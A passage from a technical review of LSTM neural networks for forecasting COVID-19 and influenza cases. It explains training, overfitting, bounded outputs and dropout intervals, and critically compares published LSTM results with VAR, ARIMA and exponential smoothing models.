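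The forget gate determines how long a value influences the forecast. If it stayed at 0.83, 0.5% of today's cell state would remain after 28 days, compared with 57% at 0.98. Since the gates depend on the inputs, a network can in principle retain old information during steady growth and drop it when the counts change abruptly.

### Scaling, loss and training

The sigmoid and tanh functions are almost flat for large inputs, so forecasters scale the counts first. The usual method is min-max scaling:

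scaled x = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Reversing the formula turns the forecast back into cases. *COVID-19 growth prediction using multivariate long short term memory* (2020) scales the later data with the minimum and maximum of the training data, as a real-time forecaster would have to. Gomez-Cravioto and colleagues instead took logarithms, subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation.

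Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, usually the mean squared error. Suppose the next day's count in the example was 6,000, or 0.60, so the forecast was 0.034 too low. The gradient, which measures how the loss changes with a weight, is 2 × (−0.034) × 0.47 = −0.032 for the output weight. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step against the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises from 1.200 to 1.203 and the forecast rises to about 5,670. Carrying the same calculation backwards through every day of the window gives the gradients for the gates. In older recurrent networks, these gradients often shrink towards zero over many days. The cell state reduces this problem because a forget gate near 1 passes the gradient back almost unchanged.

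Most COVID-19 studies used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Sheikhi and Kowsari combined it with the Huber loss in one of their networks. This loss squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones, so a single reporting spike has less influence on the weights.

An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. With more epochs, the training error usually keeps falling, while the error on new data falls at first and then rises as the weights start to fit noise. Early stopping ends training once the error on a separate validation set stops improving. Adiga and colleagues allowed up to 200 epochs with a patience of 50, meaning that training stops after 50 epochs without improvement. Nakıp, Çopur and Güzeliş (2020), in *Curse of Small Sample Size in Forecasting of the Active Cases*, stopped training when the training loss had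 not fallen for 30 epochs. That saves computing time but gives little protection against fitting noise, since the training loss can keep falling long after the forecasts start to get worse.

### Forecasting several days

Like a linear model, a network can make iterated or direct forecasts. *rfBLT* (2025) makes iterated seven-day COVID-19 forecasts from nine-day windows, while Nakıp and colleagues made direct forecasts by training a separate model for each horizon from 1 to 30 days.

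A network can also have several outputs, one for each day ahead. Sheikhi and Kowsari gave theirs three, five or seven. In their encoder-decoder version, the encoder compresses the window into a list of numbers, and the decoder generates the forecast days from that list. This design suits tasks where the input and output have different lengths.

In *Deep learning via LSTM models for COVID-19 infection forecasting in India*, Chandra, Jain and Chauhan (2021) used networks that took six past values and predicted the next four days at once. To forecast two months ahead, they fed the predictions back in as inputs. Within two weeks, the input window contains only the network's own predictions. From then on, no observed data can correct the forecast, which may settle into a pattern produced by the network's weights alone.

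### Thousands of weights and a few hundred days

An LSTM layer with h units and d inputs has

4(h(h + d) + h)

weights, because each of the three gates and the candidate has h(h + d) weights and h constants. The single unit above has 12. A layer of 32 units with one input, the size that Adiga and colleagues used, has 4 × (32 × 33 + 32) = 4,352.

Gomez-Cravioto and colleagues used a layer of 200 units followed by a layer of 100. With one input series, the first layer has 161,600 weights. The second layer receives 200 inputs from the first and has 120,400 weights, which brings the total to 282,000. Each extra input series adds 800 more. The table compares these counts with the number of days available for fitting.

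| Study | LSTM layers | Weights with one input series | Days for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues, India | 32 and 32 units | 12,672 | 396 |
| Sheikhi and Kowsari, Iran, Alpha wave | four layers of 100 units | 282,000 | about 60 |
| Gomez-Cravioto and colleagues, Mexico | 200 and 100 units | 282,000 | about 45 |

The two-series VAR with 29 lags has 118 coefficients, far fewer than the LSTM with layers of 200 and 100 units. A full year of daily counts with a 28-day window gives that LSTM only 337 training examples, or one for every 837 weights. Neighbouring examples share 27 of their 28 inputs, so 337 windows from one wave contain much less information than 337 separate outbreaks would.

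The raw count overstates the problem somewhat, because early stopping and similar techniques limit how closely a network fits its training data. But a network with far more weights than examples can still overfit, fitting the noise in that data as the fifty-series VAR would. Nakıp and colleagues measured overfitting on active cases in 71 countries from January to July 2020, using LSTM layers of at most 32 units. They used r², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the average of the data. The LSTM's r² never fell below 0.73 on the training data. On held-out data it was negative at horizons beyond 15 days, and at 30 days it was −1.45 with the best choice of inputs. Linear regression also overfitted, but it did better than the LSTM on held-out data at every horizon except 30 days.

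With so many weights, very different sets of values can fit the training data about equally well. The set that training reaches depends on the random starting weights, which a number called the seed determines. Chandra and colleagues trained every network 30 times from different starting weights. For Delhi, their encoder-decoder network with neighbouring states as inputs had a mean RMSE of 801 cases, with a standard deviation of 394 across the runs and four horizons.

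If two networks are each trained only once, luck can decide which one does better. Sheikhi and Kowsari repeated their predictions 100 times and kept the run with the smallest error. For example, if the errors average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the best of 100 runs will typically have an error near 50. A real-time forecaster cannot pick that run, because nobody knows the errors yet. Averaging the runs is fairer.

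Small changes to the network are also hard to judge. Sembiring and colleagues report a 4% gain in accuracy from modifying the output gate, but the new formula in their printed algorithm is algebraically identical to the standard one. The gain may therefore have come from the population and location inputs they added, or from differences between runs.

### Training on many regions at once

Pooling regions can make up for a shortage of data, as in the autoregression for US hospital regions. Adiga and colleagues trained one network per US state on all its counties, because a network for one small county was highly prone to overfitting. Fifty counties with a year of daily data and a 21-day window would give 17,200 examples for a one-day target, compared with 344 from a single county. Grouping the counties by the shape of their curves instead of by state brought no significant improvement.

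*Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) explains that the total complexity of separate models grows with each added series, while a pooled model, trained on all the series together, stays the same size. According to *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022), a model fitted to one series usually needs to have few parameters to be reliable, but a pooled network can have millions if its training set is large enough. The series do not need to be similar, because a sufficiently flexible pooled model can match the forecasts of separate models (*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, 2020).

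The clearest experiment comes from hydrology, where LSTM networks predict river flow from rainfall. In *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) trained networks on groups of different sizes drawn from 531 US river basins. Median accuracy kept rising as the groups grew, up to the full set, although the network trained on all the basins was not the best for every basin.

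Training one network on many regions probably helps epidemic forecasts less than it helped Kratzert and colleagues' river forecasts. They had about ten years of training data for each basin, with many separate floods. Counties in one state tend to go through the same wave at about the same time, under the same rules and with the same variant, so a hundred counties provide far fewer than a hundred independent waves. Regions that differ in timing, such as countries on different continents, add more variety but also differ more in testing and reporting.

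### Adding mobility and other inputs

Another response is to give the network more information about each day. Gomez-Cravioto and colleagues added weather and Google's mobility reports, which measure how visits to places such as shops, parks and transit stations differ from normal. They ranked the inputs by their correlation with later cases in Mexico. The correlation was 0.92 for cases 14 days earlier and −0.79 for transit use 28 days earlier.

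The second figure means that fewer journeys went with more cases four weeks later, the opposite of what contact between people would produce. This is probably because Mexicans stopped travelling in the spring of 2020 while the first wave was still growing. A network trained on that period may learn to predict rising cases from low mobility, and its forecasts would then go wrong when people start travelling again.

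Extra inputs cause two more difficulties. Mobility is known only up to the forecast date, so an iterated forecast needs a forecast of mobility as well. An input that never changes, such as a country's latitude, can help only in a pooled network, because a network trained on one country has no variation in that input to learn from. When Nakıp and colleagues let an automatic procedure choose among past counts and 36 country characteristics, it kept only past counts for the LSTM, except at the 30-day horizon, where it also kept GDP.

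### Intervals from dropout

The network described so far forecasts a single number for each day. Adiga and colleagues obtained intervals with Monte Carlo dropout. Ordinary dropout reduces overfitting by setting a random share of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step, 20% in their network, and scaling up the rest to compensate, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one unit. Forecasters normally switch dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same window through the network many times, with different units missing each time. From 1,000 forecasts sorted by size, the 100th and 900th are the ends of an 80% interval.

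Suppose a forecast of 10,000 cases is the sum of ten equal contributions of 1,000. With a dropout rate of 20%, each run drops two contributions on average and multiplies the rest by 1.25. The forecasts still average 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,600. A dropout rate of 50% would raise the standard deviation to about 3,200. In practice, training adapts the weights to the dropout rate, but the width of the interval still depends partly on the rate the forecaster chose.

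Dropout also captures only some of the uncertainty. Its runs differ because the network's weights are uncertain, but the next count also varies because of reporting noise and changes in behaviour. Intervals from dropout alone are often too narrow, so forecasters need to check the intervals' coverage on past data. Repeated training has a similar limit. Chandra and colleagues show 95% confidence intervals across their 30 runs. These describe how much forecasts vary between the trained networks, so they should not be read as ranges that will contain the actual count 95% of the time.

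### When the next wave is larger

India's daily new cases peaked at 97,894 in the first wave, in September 2020, and at 401,078 in the second, in May 2021. If a forecaster had scaled the data by the first peak, the network would have trained on inputs no higher than 1 and then received inputs of up to 4.1 in the second wave.

For example, if the single unit from earlier keeps its weights and the previous day's state, but today's count rises from 5,000 to 41,000 (x = 4.1), all three gates exceed 0.98 and the candidate is almost exactly 1. The cell state is 1.60, the hidden state is 0.91 and the forecast is about 10,900 cases, roughly a quarter of today's count. Doubling today's count to 82,000 raises the forecast by less than 200. The forecast cannot exceed 12,000 at any case count, because the hidden state stays below 1 and the output weight is 1.2.

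The outputs of larger networks are bounded too. Toller, Geiger and Hussain (2024) prove in *Activation Bottleneck* that any network of this standard kind has a bounded output if one of its layers does, so its error on an unbounded series can grow without limit. They trained an LSTM with ten units on the part of a straight line between −10 and 10, then tested it from −20 to 20. It could not follow the line, but a version with linear functions in place of tanh did so easily. Adding an unbounded layer after the LSTM, as in Adiga and colleagues' network, still leaves the output bounded because that layer's inputs are bounded.

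Epidemics are finite, so the ceiling on an LSTM's forecasts matters in practice only if the next peak exceeds it. With a linear output layer, the ceiling is roughly the sum of the absolute output weights, and nothing in training pushes that sum much above what is needed to fit the training data. Kratzert and colleagues compared the ceilings of their networks with later river flows. More than 6,000 daily flows exceeded the ceiling of the network trained on just the basin where they were measured, while 10 exceeded the ceiling of the network trained on pooled basins. Training on a region together with others that have already had a large wave should similarly help an epidemic model.

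Even a high enough ceiling does not guarantee a good forecast, because the network may not reach it. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 196 Swiss river catchments, where the highest flow in the training data was 183 mm a day. The ceiling on their predictions was only 73 mm, and the networks never predicted more than 60 mm, even when given an unrealistic 1,000 mm of rain a day. The gates kept the extreme rainfall out of many cell states that had not saturated. Using four times as many units and adding the US basins to the training data raised the highest prediction to 110 mm, still far below the largest flows in the training data.

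Min-max scaling can hide the problem in a retrospective test. Chandra and colleagues divided by the highest daily count in the entire data set, including the test period, so no input could exceed 1. A forecaster working before the peak would not know that maximum.

Toller and colleagues recommend a skip connection, which carries the input past the bounded layer to the output. For example, a network that predicts only the change from the last observed count starts its forecast from the current level, however high that is. Combining the network with a linear model that handles the trend has a similar effect. Replacing tanh also removes the bound, at the risk of unstable training. *Short-Term Forecasting COVID-19 Cases In Turkey Using Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2020) compared tanh with the exponential linear unit, which has no upper limit, and adopted the latter. Frequent retraining also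 helps because each update brings the latest counts into the training range, and Adiga and colleagues retrained every week.

Taking logarithms of the case counts before they reach the network reduces the gap between large and small waves. *An Improved Method for the Fitting and Prediction* (2020) does this only when recent counts vary widely. If the training data for India ran from 100 cases a day to the first peak and were scaled from 0 to 1, the second peak would be 4.1 without logarithms and 1.2 with them. Using growth rates instead of counts reduces the gap further, because a wave of 400,000 cases a day can grow at the same weekly rate as one of 4,000. But a variant that spreads faster than any earlier one still produces growth rates outside the training range.

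## Which model won when they were compared on the same series?

LSTM networks had lower errors than VAR or ARIMA models in most of the retrospective tests that compared them. Several of those results are based on a few days of test data or on a comparison with a VAR that had too many coefficients. In one test, a simple smoothing method was clearly more accurate than the LSTM.

### VAR against LSTM

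Gomez-Cravioto and colleagues made the most direct comparison on COVID-19 data. They forecast daily cases and deaths in Mexico during the first wave of 2020, using past counts, weather and mobility. They log-transformed, differenced and smoothed the series and cut it to 56 days. They trained both models on the first 80% of the data and forecast the rest, about 11 days. The VAR used seven lags and the LSTM used a 28-day window.

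| Target | VAR, RMSE | LSTM, RMSE | Reduction implied by these RMSEs | Reduction stated in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cases | 630 | 275 | 56% | 47% |
| Daily deaths | 208 | 32 | 85% | 33% |

The stated reductions appear in the study's discussion and conclusion, but they do not follow from its results. Gomez-Cravioto and colleagues also report a BIC of 71 for the LSTM and 6,994 for the VAR on daily cases. These numbers are not comparable because the LSTM's BIC almost certainly leaves out the penalty for its 282,000 weights. With 45 days of training data, BIC adds about 3.8 points per parameter, so that penalty would exceed a million.

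The VAR was also poor in absolute terms. Gomez-Cravioto and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to Mexico's running totals, which rises fastest around 18 May, at about 2,240 cases and 250 deaths a day. The VAR's RMSE of 208 deaths is therefore not far from what a forecast of zero deaths every day would score.

The number of coefficients probably explains this. Input screening kept nine series for the model of cases. If the VAR used all nine with seven lags, it had 64 coefficients per equation, but only 38 of the 45 training days have a full set of past values. Such a VAR fits the noise in its training data, as the fifty-series VAR would. A VAR of cases and deaths alone would have needed 15 coefficients per equation.

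The LSTM's result is hard to interpret too. A 28-day window leaves only 17 training examples in 45 days. The smoothing gave each new day a weight of 0.2 and the previous smoothed value 0.8, which makes neighbouring values nearly equal and therefore easy to predict. Gomez-Cravioto and colleagues do not state how far ahead they forecast, or whether they scored the forecasts against smoothed or reported counts. Their dates also conflict. The results use data up to 21 May 2020, but the discussion gives the training period as 22 January to 22 March, which would include only 24 days after Mexico's first case.

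Months later, the study tested the LSTM again on data from 14 October to 3 November 2020. The LSTM's RMSE was 1,411 for cases and 264 for deaths, five and eight times the earlier figures. The study gives no VAR result for those weeks, so it doesn't show whether the LSTM was still more accurate.

Murayama, Shimizu and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test of the same two models in *Predicting regional influenza epidemics with uncertainty estimation using commuting data in Japan*. They forecast weekly patient numbers in all 47 Japanese prefectures, one to five weeks ahead, over four seasons. For each season, they trained the models on three earlier years and used one more year for validation. The table gives the MAE averaged over the prefectures, with the VAR first and the LSTM second.

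| Season | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 181 / 150 | 248 / 259 | 314 / 376 | 456 / 514 | 607 / 713 |
| 2017–18 | 238 / 217 | 420 / 367 | 699 / 451 | 663 / 517 | 988 / 595 |
| 2018–19 | 239 / 167 | 341 / 263 | 580 / 311 | 822 / 369 | 1,035 / 417 |
| 2019–20 | 127 / 125 | 326 / 263 | 545 / 286 | 687 / 369 | 857 / 434 |

The LSTM had the lower error in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The VAR won only in 2016–17, when forecasting two to five weeks ahead. In the other three seasons, the VAR's five-week error was 1.7 to 2.5 times the LSTM's. The LSTM's two-week MAE is listed as 263.39 in both of the last two seasons, which looks like a copying mistake.

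The gap is smaller at short horizons, where it also depends on the measure. Murayama and colleagues also report R², which, like the RMSE, gives more weight to large errors. The VAR had the higher R² in three of the four seasons when forecasting one week ahead, and in two of them when forecasting two weeks ahead.

This VAR also had many coefficients to estimate from little data. With 47 prefectures and five weekly lags, each equation has 236 coefficients, but three years of training data give only 151 usable weeks. Murayama and colleagues made estimation possible by penalising the squared coefficients, which shrinks them towards zero but keeps every prefecture in every equation. The LSTM received 26 weeks of past values instead of five, and had 7,332 training samples because each prefecture supplied its own 156 weeks. The test therefore compares a VAR that is short of data with a network that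 has a fair amount, and a sparse or pooled VAR might have done better.

Murayama and colleagues used the VAR and the LSTM as baselines for their own network, which uses commuting flows between prefectures. Their network had the lowest MAE of all six models at five weeks in every season, for example 225 in 2018–19 against 417 for the LSTM. Researchers usually tune their own model more carefully than the baselines, so better tuning may have reduced the errors of both the VAR and the LSTM.

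### ARIMA and exponential smoothing against LSTM

Exponential smoothing is an older family of methods that forecasts from running averages in which recent values count most. The Holt-Winters version keeps running estimates of the current level, the trend and any seasonal pattern. Its damped form shrinks the trend by a fixed factor φ at each step, so the forecast h days ahead is

ŷ(t+h) = level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × trend + seasonal term

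If a running total stands at 100,000 cases and is growing by 3,000 a day, the forecast for day 15 is 145,000 without damping or a seasonal pattern. With a damping factor of φ = 0.96, it is about 133,000, because the daily increase shrinks to 54% of its starting value by day 15.

This method won the comparison in *Short-Term Forecasting COVID-19 Cases In Turkey Using Long Short-Term Memory Network*. Each model used 30 days of total confirmed cases, from 24 March to 23 April 2020, to forecast the next 15 days. Prophet, which was also compared, is an open-source forecasting tool that fits a trend with occasional changes of slope plus seasonal effects. The errors are percentages of the running total.

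| Method | Error on day 1 | Error on day 15 | MAPE over 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped Holt-Winters, φ = 0.96 | 0.12% | 0.34% | 0.47% |
| LSTM, cases and deaths as inputs | 0.69% | 2.68% | 0.99% |
| LSTM, cases only | 0.45% | 4.67% | 1.69% |
| ARIMA(6,1,0) | 0.52% | 6.06% | 3.24% |
| Prophet | 4.34% | 15.86% | 6.88% |

The LSTM's lead over ARIMA depends on its activation function, the exponential linear unit. With tanh, the LSTM's error was 3.33%, slightly worse than ARIMA's. Adding deaths raised the tanh network's error to 3.71%, although it helped the other version. The researchers picked the exponential linear unit after seeing the errors on the same 15 days, so the published LSTM error is somewhat optimistic.

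Damped Holt-Winters did so well partly because Turkey's first wave had passed its peak. Daily cases were falling and the running total was flattening, as a damped trend assumes. In mid-March, when cases were accelerating, the same method would have forecast far too few. Still, the study set out to show the value of LSTM networks but found that a method with a handful of parameters forecast better than they did.

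Tests in four other countries gave no clear winner. *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting of COVID-19 Cases* (Barman, 2020) compared an ARIMA(1,2,2) model with five LSTM designs on total confirmed cases in the United States, Italy, Spain and Germany up to 25 May 2020. The models forecast cases one, three and five days ahead, and each country's test set had ten sequences. Barman trained each network from 100 random starts and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data, which a forecaster could also do in real time. The table shows the MAPE, averaged over the five forecast days, for the simplest LSTM with two window lengths.

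| Country | LSTM, 3-day window | LSTM, 6-day window | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77% | 0.61% | 0.60% |
| Italy | 0.58% | 0.20% | 0.29% |
| Spain | 0.90% | 0.60% | 0.68% |
| Germany | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.45% |

Whether the LSTM or ARIMA won more often depended on the LSTM's window length. Across all four countries and three horizons, the LSTM beat ARIMA in 4 of 12 comparisons with a three-day window and 7 of 12 with a six-day window. The more elaborate designs were no more reliable. A stacked LSTM, which passes the output of one LSTM layer to another, had a five-day error of 3.4% for the United States with the shorter window and 0.61% with the longer one.

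Barman also found that ARIMA slightly overestimated the totals and the LSTMs slightly underestimated them. ARIMA's overestimate is consistent with its two rounds of differencing, which make it extend a running total by roughly the latest daily increase. That is too much when daily cases are falling, as they were in western Europe that May. The LSTMs may have underestimated the totals because a running total always moves beyond the range of the training data, where the LSTMs' predictions level off.

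*Comparing Econometrics Approach Vs. Deep Learning Approach in Forecasting Covid-19 Infections* (Nosier, El-Shobaky and Salah, 2022) compared ARIMA, an LSTM and an autoregressive distributed lag (ARDL) model on Egypt's daily cases and deaths from March 2020 to March 2021. An ARDL model resembles a single equation of a VAR and predicts one series from its own past and from current and past values of other variables, in this case mobility. The LSTM was slightly better, even without mobility data.

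Nosier and colleagues also summarise earlier tests. In the most informative one, ArunKumar and colleagues (2022) forecast two months ahead, up to 22 August 2021, for ten countries: the United States, Brazil, India, Russia, South Africa, Mexico, Peru, Chile, the United Kingdom and Iran. They compared ARIMA and SARIMA, which adds seasonal terms such as a link to the same weekday last week, with the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a similar but simpler network with two gates. The table shows the number of countries in which each kind of model had the lowest error.

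| Series | ARIMA or SARIMA best | LSTM or GRU best |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 6 | 4 |
| Recoveries | 6 | 4 |
| Deaths | 0 | 10 |

Deep learning won on deaths in most countries, but the linear models won most of the comparisons on infections and recoveries. Nosier and colleagues conclude more broadly that deep learning won in most countries.

Other cited tests favour neural networks more uniformly. Saba and Elsheikh (2020) forecast cases in Egypt with ARIMA and a small autoregressive neural network. ARIMA's error grew from 3.08% one day ahead to 29.48% ten days ahead, while the network's stayed between 1.12% and 4.89%. Elsheikh and colleagues (2021) found the LSTM more accurate than both of those models for six countries, including Brazil, India and the United States. Sheikhi and Kowsari report that Kirbaş and colleagues also found the LSTM more accurate than ARIMA in eight European countries,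 with data up to 3 May 2020. Chandra and colleagues cite a worldwide test by Istaiteh and colleagues in which neural networks beat ARIMA, but a convolutional network, which scans the series for short local patterns, beat the LSTM.

### Neural networks against each other

Many papers compare neural networks only with each other, so they can't show whether any of them was worth using instead of a linear model. Chandra and colleagues, for example, forecast daily cases in India for the next four days with a plain LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM (which processes the input window both forwards and backwards) and an encoder-decoder LSTM. In one design, they trained on data up to 15 May 2021 and tested on data from 16 May to 27 September. In another, they assigned windows to training and testing at random, so most test windows had training data both before and after them. The table gives the mean RMSE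 for the whole of India over 30 runs.

| Network, past cases only | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 19,734 | 35,540 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 21,058 | 37,948 |
| Encoder-decoder LSTM | 10,732 | 62,595 |

The encoder-decoder network was the best of the three on the random split but the worst on the chronological one, which is closer to real forecasting. Adding the series of individual states as inputs cut the chronological errors for India to between 9,271 and 15,250 and made the bidirectional network the best. For Delhi, adding neighbouring states raised the lowest error from 242 to 801. Across India, Delhi and Maharashtra, with and without the extra inputs, the bidirectional network had the lowest error in three of the six chronological tests, the encoder-decoder in two and the plain LSTM in one.

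Sheikhi and Kowsari cite the Indian study as evidence for the encoder-decoder LSTM, which also came first in their own study. They forecast running totals of cases and deaths three, five and seven days ahead for Iran, Asia and the world, separately for the periods in 2021 when the Alpha and Delta variants dominated. The encoder-decoder LSTM had the lowest MAPE in 21 of 36 comparisons, the bidirectional LSTM in 9, the GRU in 5 and a convolutional LSTM in 1. In Iran, the smallest of the three regions, the encoder-decoder LSTM, the bidirectional LSTM and the GRU tied with four wins each.

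Sheikhi and Kowsari kept only the best of 100 runs, so this ranking favors networks whose results vary widely between runs. Their error figures are also hard to compare with those from other studies. They must have calculated RMSE on scaled data, because they report a value of 0.025 for worldwide totals of more than 100 million cases, and the percentage errors may come from scaled data too.

*Jakarta Pandemic to Endemic Transition* (Pontoh, Toharudin and colleagues, 2022) compared an LSTM with a neural autoregression on daily data for Jakarta from March 2020 to April 2022. The neural autoregression predicts the next count from a fixed set of past counts, like an ordinary autoregression, but passes them through one layer of nonlinear units. It had a lower RMSE than the LSTM for cases (459 against 965) but a higher one for deaths (9.4 against 6.7).

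But the two models do not seem to have faced the same test data. For deaths, the LSTM had the lower RMSE but also the lower R², 0.81 against 0.84. With the usual definition of R², that cannot happen on a single set of outcomes. R² is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the outcomes, so the published pairs of numbers imply how much the outcomes varied:

| Target | Implied standard deviation, neural autoregression | Implied standard deviation, LSTM |
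|---|---|---|
| Daily cases | 1,890 | 3,750 |
| Daily deaths | 24 | 15 |

Pontoh and colleagues tested the LSTM on the last 153 days, which include the Omicron wave, when Jakarta had record cases but far fewer deaths than in the Delta wave. The larger spread in cases and smaller spread in deaths fit that period. They describe no such split for the neural autoregression, so its errors may cover the whole series, including the training days. If so, the LSTM may have appeared worse on cases and better on deaths only because the two models were scored on different waves.

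### A test with many forecast dates

A single test window is weak evidence of a model's usual accuracy, because a method can suit one phase of a wave and fail in the next. Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, avoided this by making a new forecast every Sunday for 51 weeks, from March 2020 to March 2021, in six large US states. Each model used the previous two months of data to forecast the next two weeks. This gave about 300 forecasts per model at each horizon, covering rises, peaks and declines.

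Banholzer and colleagues compared three statistical models with two epidemiological tools, but included no LSTM or VAR. The statistical models were SARIMA, Prophet and a Gaussian process, which treats counts on nearby days as correlated and uses those correlations to forecast. The epidemiological tools, EpiEstim and EpiNow2, estimate the reproduction number and project infections from it. The researchers scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the absolute error to a full probability forecast and which the WIS approximates. They applied it to the logarithm of cases, so an error of a factor of two counts the same in a small wave as in a large one.

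The Gaussian process did best in all six states. SARIMA scored about the same as the two epidemiological tools, and the difference between its score and the Gaussian process's two weeks ahead was not statistically significant. Prophet had the worst scores but was the best at identifying weeks in which cases would rise by more than 25%. The differences between models were much smaller than in Mexico or Turkey. SARIMA's settings also suited a weekly cycle, since it used the change from the same day a week earlier.

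### Where the results agree

The table lists the comparisons together, with the amount of data behind each one.

| Study | Place and target | Horizon | Main rivals | Data and test | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez-Cravioto and colleagues | Mexico, daily cases and deaths | not stated | VAR, LSTM | 56 days, last 11 for testing | LSTM |
| Murayama and colleagues | Japan, weekly influenza patients | 1–5 weeks | VAR, LSTM, other networks | four test seasons, 47 prefectures | LSTM over VAR in 16 of 20 comparisons |
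| *Short-Term Forecasting COVID-19 Cases In Turkey Using Long Short-Term Memory Network* | Turkey, total cases | 15 days | Holt-Winters, LSTM, ARIMA, Prophet | 30 days, then one 15-day test | damped Holt-Winters |
| Barman | four countries, total cases | 1–5 days | ARIMA, five LSTMs | about three months, ten test sequences per country | no clear winner |
| Nosier and colleagues | Egypt, daily cases and deaths | short term | ARIMA, ARDL, LSTM | one year | LSTM, slightly |
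| ArunKumar and colleagues | ten countries, infections, recoveries and deaths | 2 months | ARIMA, SARIMA, LSTM, GRU | forecasts up to August 2021 | linear for infections, LSTM or GRU for deaths |
| Chandra and colleagues | India, daily cases | 4 days | three LSTMs | 17 months, last four and a half for testing | varies with place and inputs |
| Sheikhi and Kowsari | Iran, Asia and world, total cases and deaths | 3–7 days | four recurrent networks | three to four months, last quarter for testing | encoder-decoder LSTM |
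| Pontoh and colleagues | Jakarta, daily cases and deaths | 7 days | neural autoregression, LSTM | 764 days, last 153 for testing the LSTM | one win each |
| Banholzer and colleagues | six US states, daily cases | 1–2 weeks | SARIMA, Prophet, Gaussian process, EpiEstim, EpiNow2 | 51 weekly forecasts per state | Gaussian process |

The most consistent pattern is that linear models and LSTMs perform similarly over the next few days or the next week, but the linear models often do worse further out. In Japan, the VAR was competitive with the LSTM at one week but had about twice its error at five weeks in two of the seasons. In Turkey, ARIMA started level with the LSTM but was less accurate by day 15. This is probably because a linear model with a differenced series keeps extending recent growth, while a network's bounded output limits how extreme its forecast can become. The success of the damped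 trend in Turkey suggests that a linear model can get the same protection with little added complexity.

This pattern has exceptions. Barman's results show no trend over five days, and Nakıp and colleagues found that linear regression beat the LSTM on held-out data from 71 countries at every horizon except 30 days. On influenza, a 2026 comparison found that most of the best models for forecasting one to four weeks ahead were neural networks, which agrees with the Japanese result.

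Recurrent networks outperformed other models more clearly on deaths than on cases. The LSTM's lead in Mexico was larger for deaths, and an LSTM or GRU won on deaths in all ten countries that ArunKumar and colleagues tested. Much of the Mexican gap is probably due to the overloaded VAR, so most of the support for this pattern comes from a single study of forecasts two months ahead. These results don't explain why networks would do better on deaths. A VAR with a sensible number of lags on cases should have its greatest advantage when forecasting deaths, but neither VAR study tested one.

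A longer series did not consistently give the LSTM a larger advantage. It won with 56 days of data in Mexico, lost to Holt-Winters with 30 days in Turkey, and was only slightly better with a year in Egypt. Its most convincing win was in Japan, where it was trained on three years of data from 47 prefectures. This agrees with the finding that pooling many series helps large networks.

The number of separate test periods matters more. Mexico and Turkey each offer one short window from one phase of one wave. Barman's ten sequences per country overlap and come from the same few weeks, so they are closer to one test than to ten. Japan has four seasons, and at most forecast horizons the LSTM won three of them. If two models were equally good, one or the other would still win at least three of four seasons about 63% of the time, so the size of the LSTM's margin is better evidence than the number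 of seasons it won. Adiga and colleagues ran linear and LSTM models side by side in real time, every week, on US counties.

None of the nine studies with their own results section here included the naive baseline, so some winning models may have beaten only a model that was worse than the naive forecast. In Japan in 2019–20, R² at five weeks was −3.46 for the VAR and −0.32 for the LSTM, so both did worse than a constant forecast equal to the season's average would have done. Barman chose the ARIMA orders by searching p, d and q from 1 to 3, which could not test whether the random walk, ARIMA(0,1,0), would have been enough.

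## Why do many published errors look so small?

Some COVID-19 papers report forecast errors below 1%, and a few report errors below 0.01%. Reported cases depend on test queues, laboratory backlogs and people's behaviour, so errors this small need explaining. Much of the explanation is how researchers prepared the counts, which quantity they scored and how few days they tested the forecasts on.

### A VAR study of three Gulf countries

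Rajab, Kamalov and Cherukuri (2022), in *Forecasting COVID-19*, fitted a VAR model to daily new cases and deaths in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. They chose these countries for their extensive testing and used data from 20 March 2020 to 20 March 2021. They replaced each daily count with a 7-day rolling average and took first differences. They chose 29 lags for the UAE and Saudi Arabia and 28 for Kuwait, based on plots, correlations and the AIC. They fitted the models to data up to 10 March 2021 and forecast the next ten days.

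| Country | MAE, new cases per day | MAPE, new cases | MAPE, running total | Implied daily cases | Implied running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 7.45 | 0.35% | 0.0017% | 2,130 | 438,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.41 | 2.03% | 0.002% | 365 | 370,000 |
| Kuwait | 49.78 | 3.75% | 0.024% | 1,330 | 207,000 |

The last two columns show the approximate count behind each percentage, calculated by dividing the MAE by the MAPE. The percentage errors for new deaths were 10.75% in the UAE, 1.29% in Saudi Arabia and 10.55% in Kuwait. Rajab and colleagues conclude that their model is substantially more accurate than those in the literature.

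### Averages that contain known counts

Smoothing the counts makes them easier to forecast, but Rajab and colleagues had good reason to do it. A 7-day average removes the weekday cycle and much of the reporting noise, and hospitals plan for the coming week more than for a single day.

A trailing 7-day average covers one day and the six days before it. On 10 March, a forecaster already knows six of the seven counts in the average for 11 March, five of those in the average for 12 March, and one fewer for each later day. The average for 17 March is the first that contains only unknown counts. The ten test averages contain 70 daily counts in total, of which the forecaster already knows 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21, or 30%. The table shows the effect for a forecaster who overestimates every unknown daily count by 10%.

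| Day of the test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known counts, out of 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
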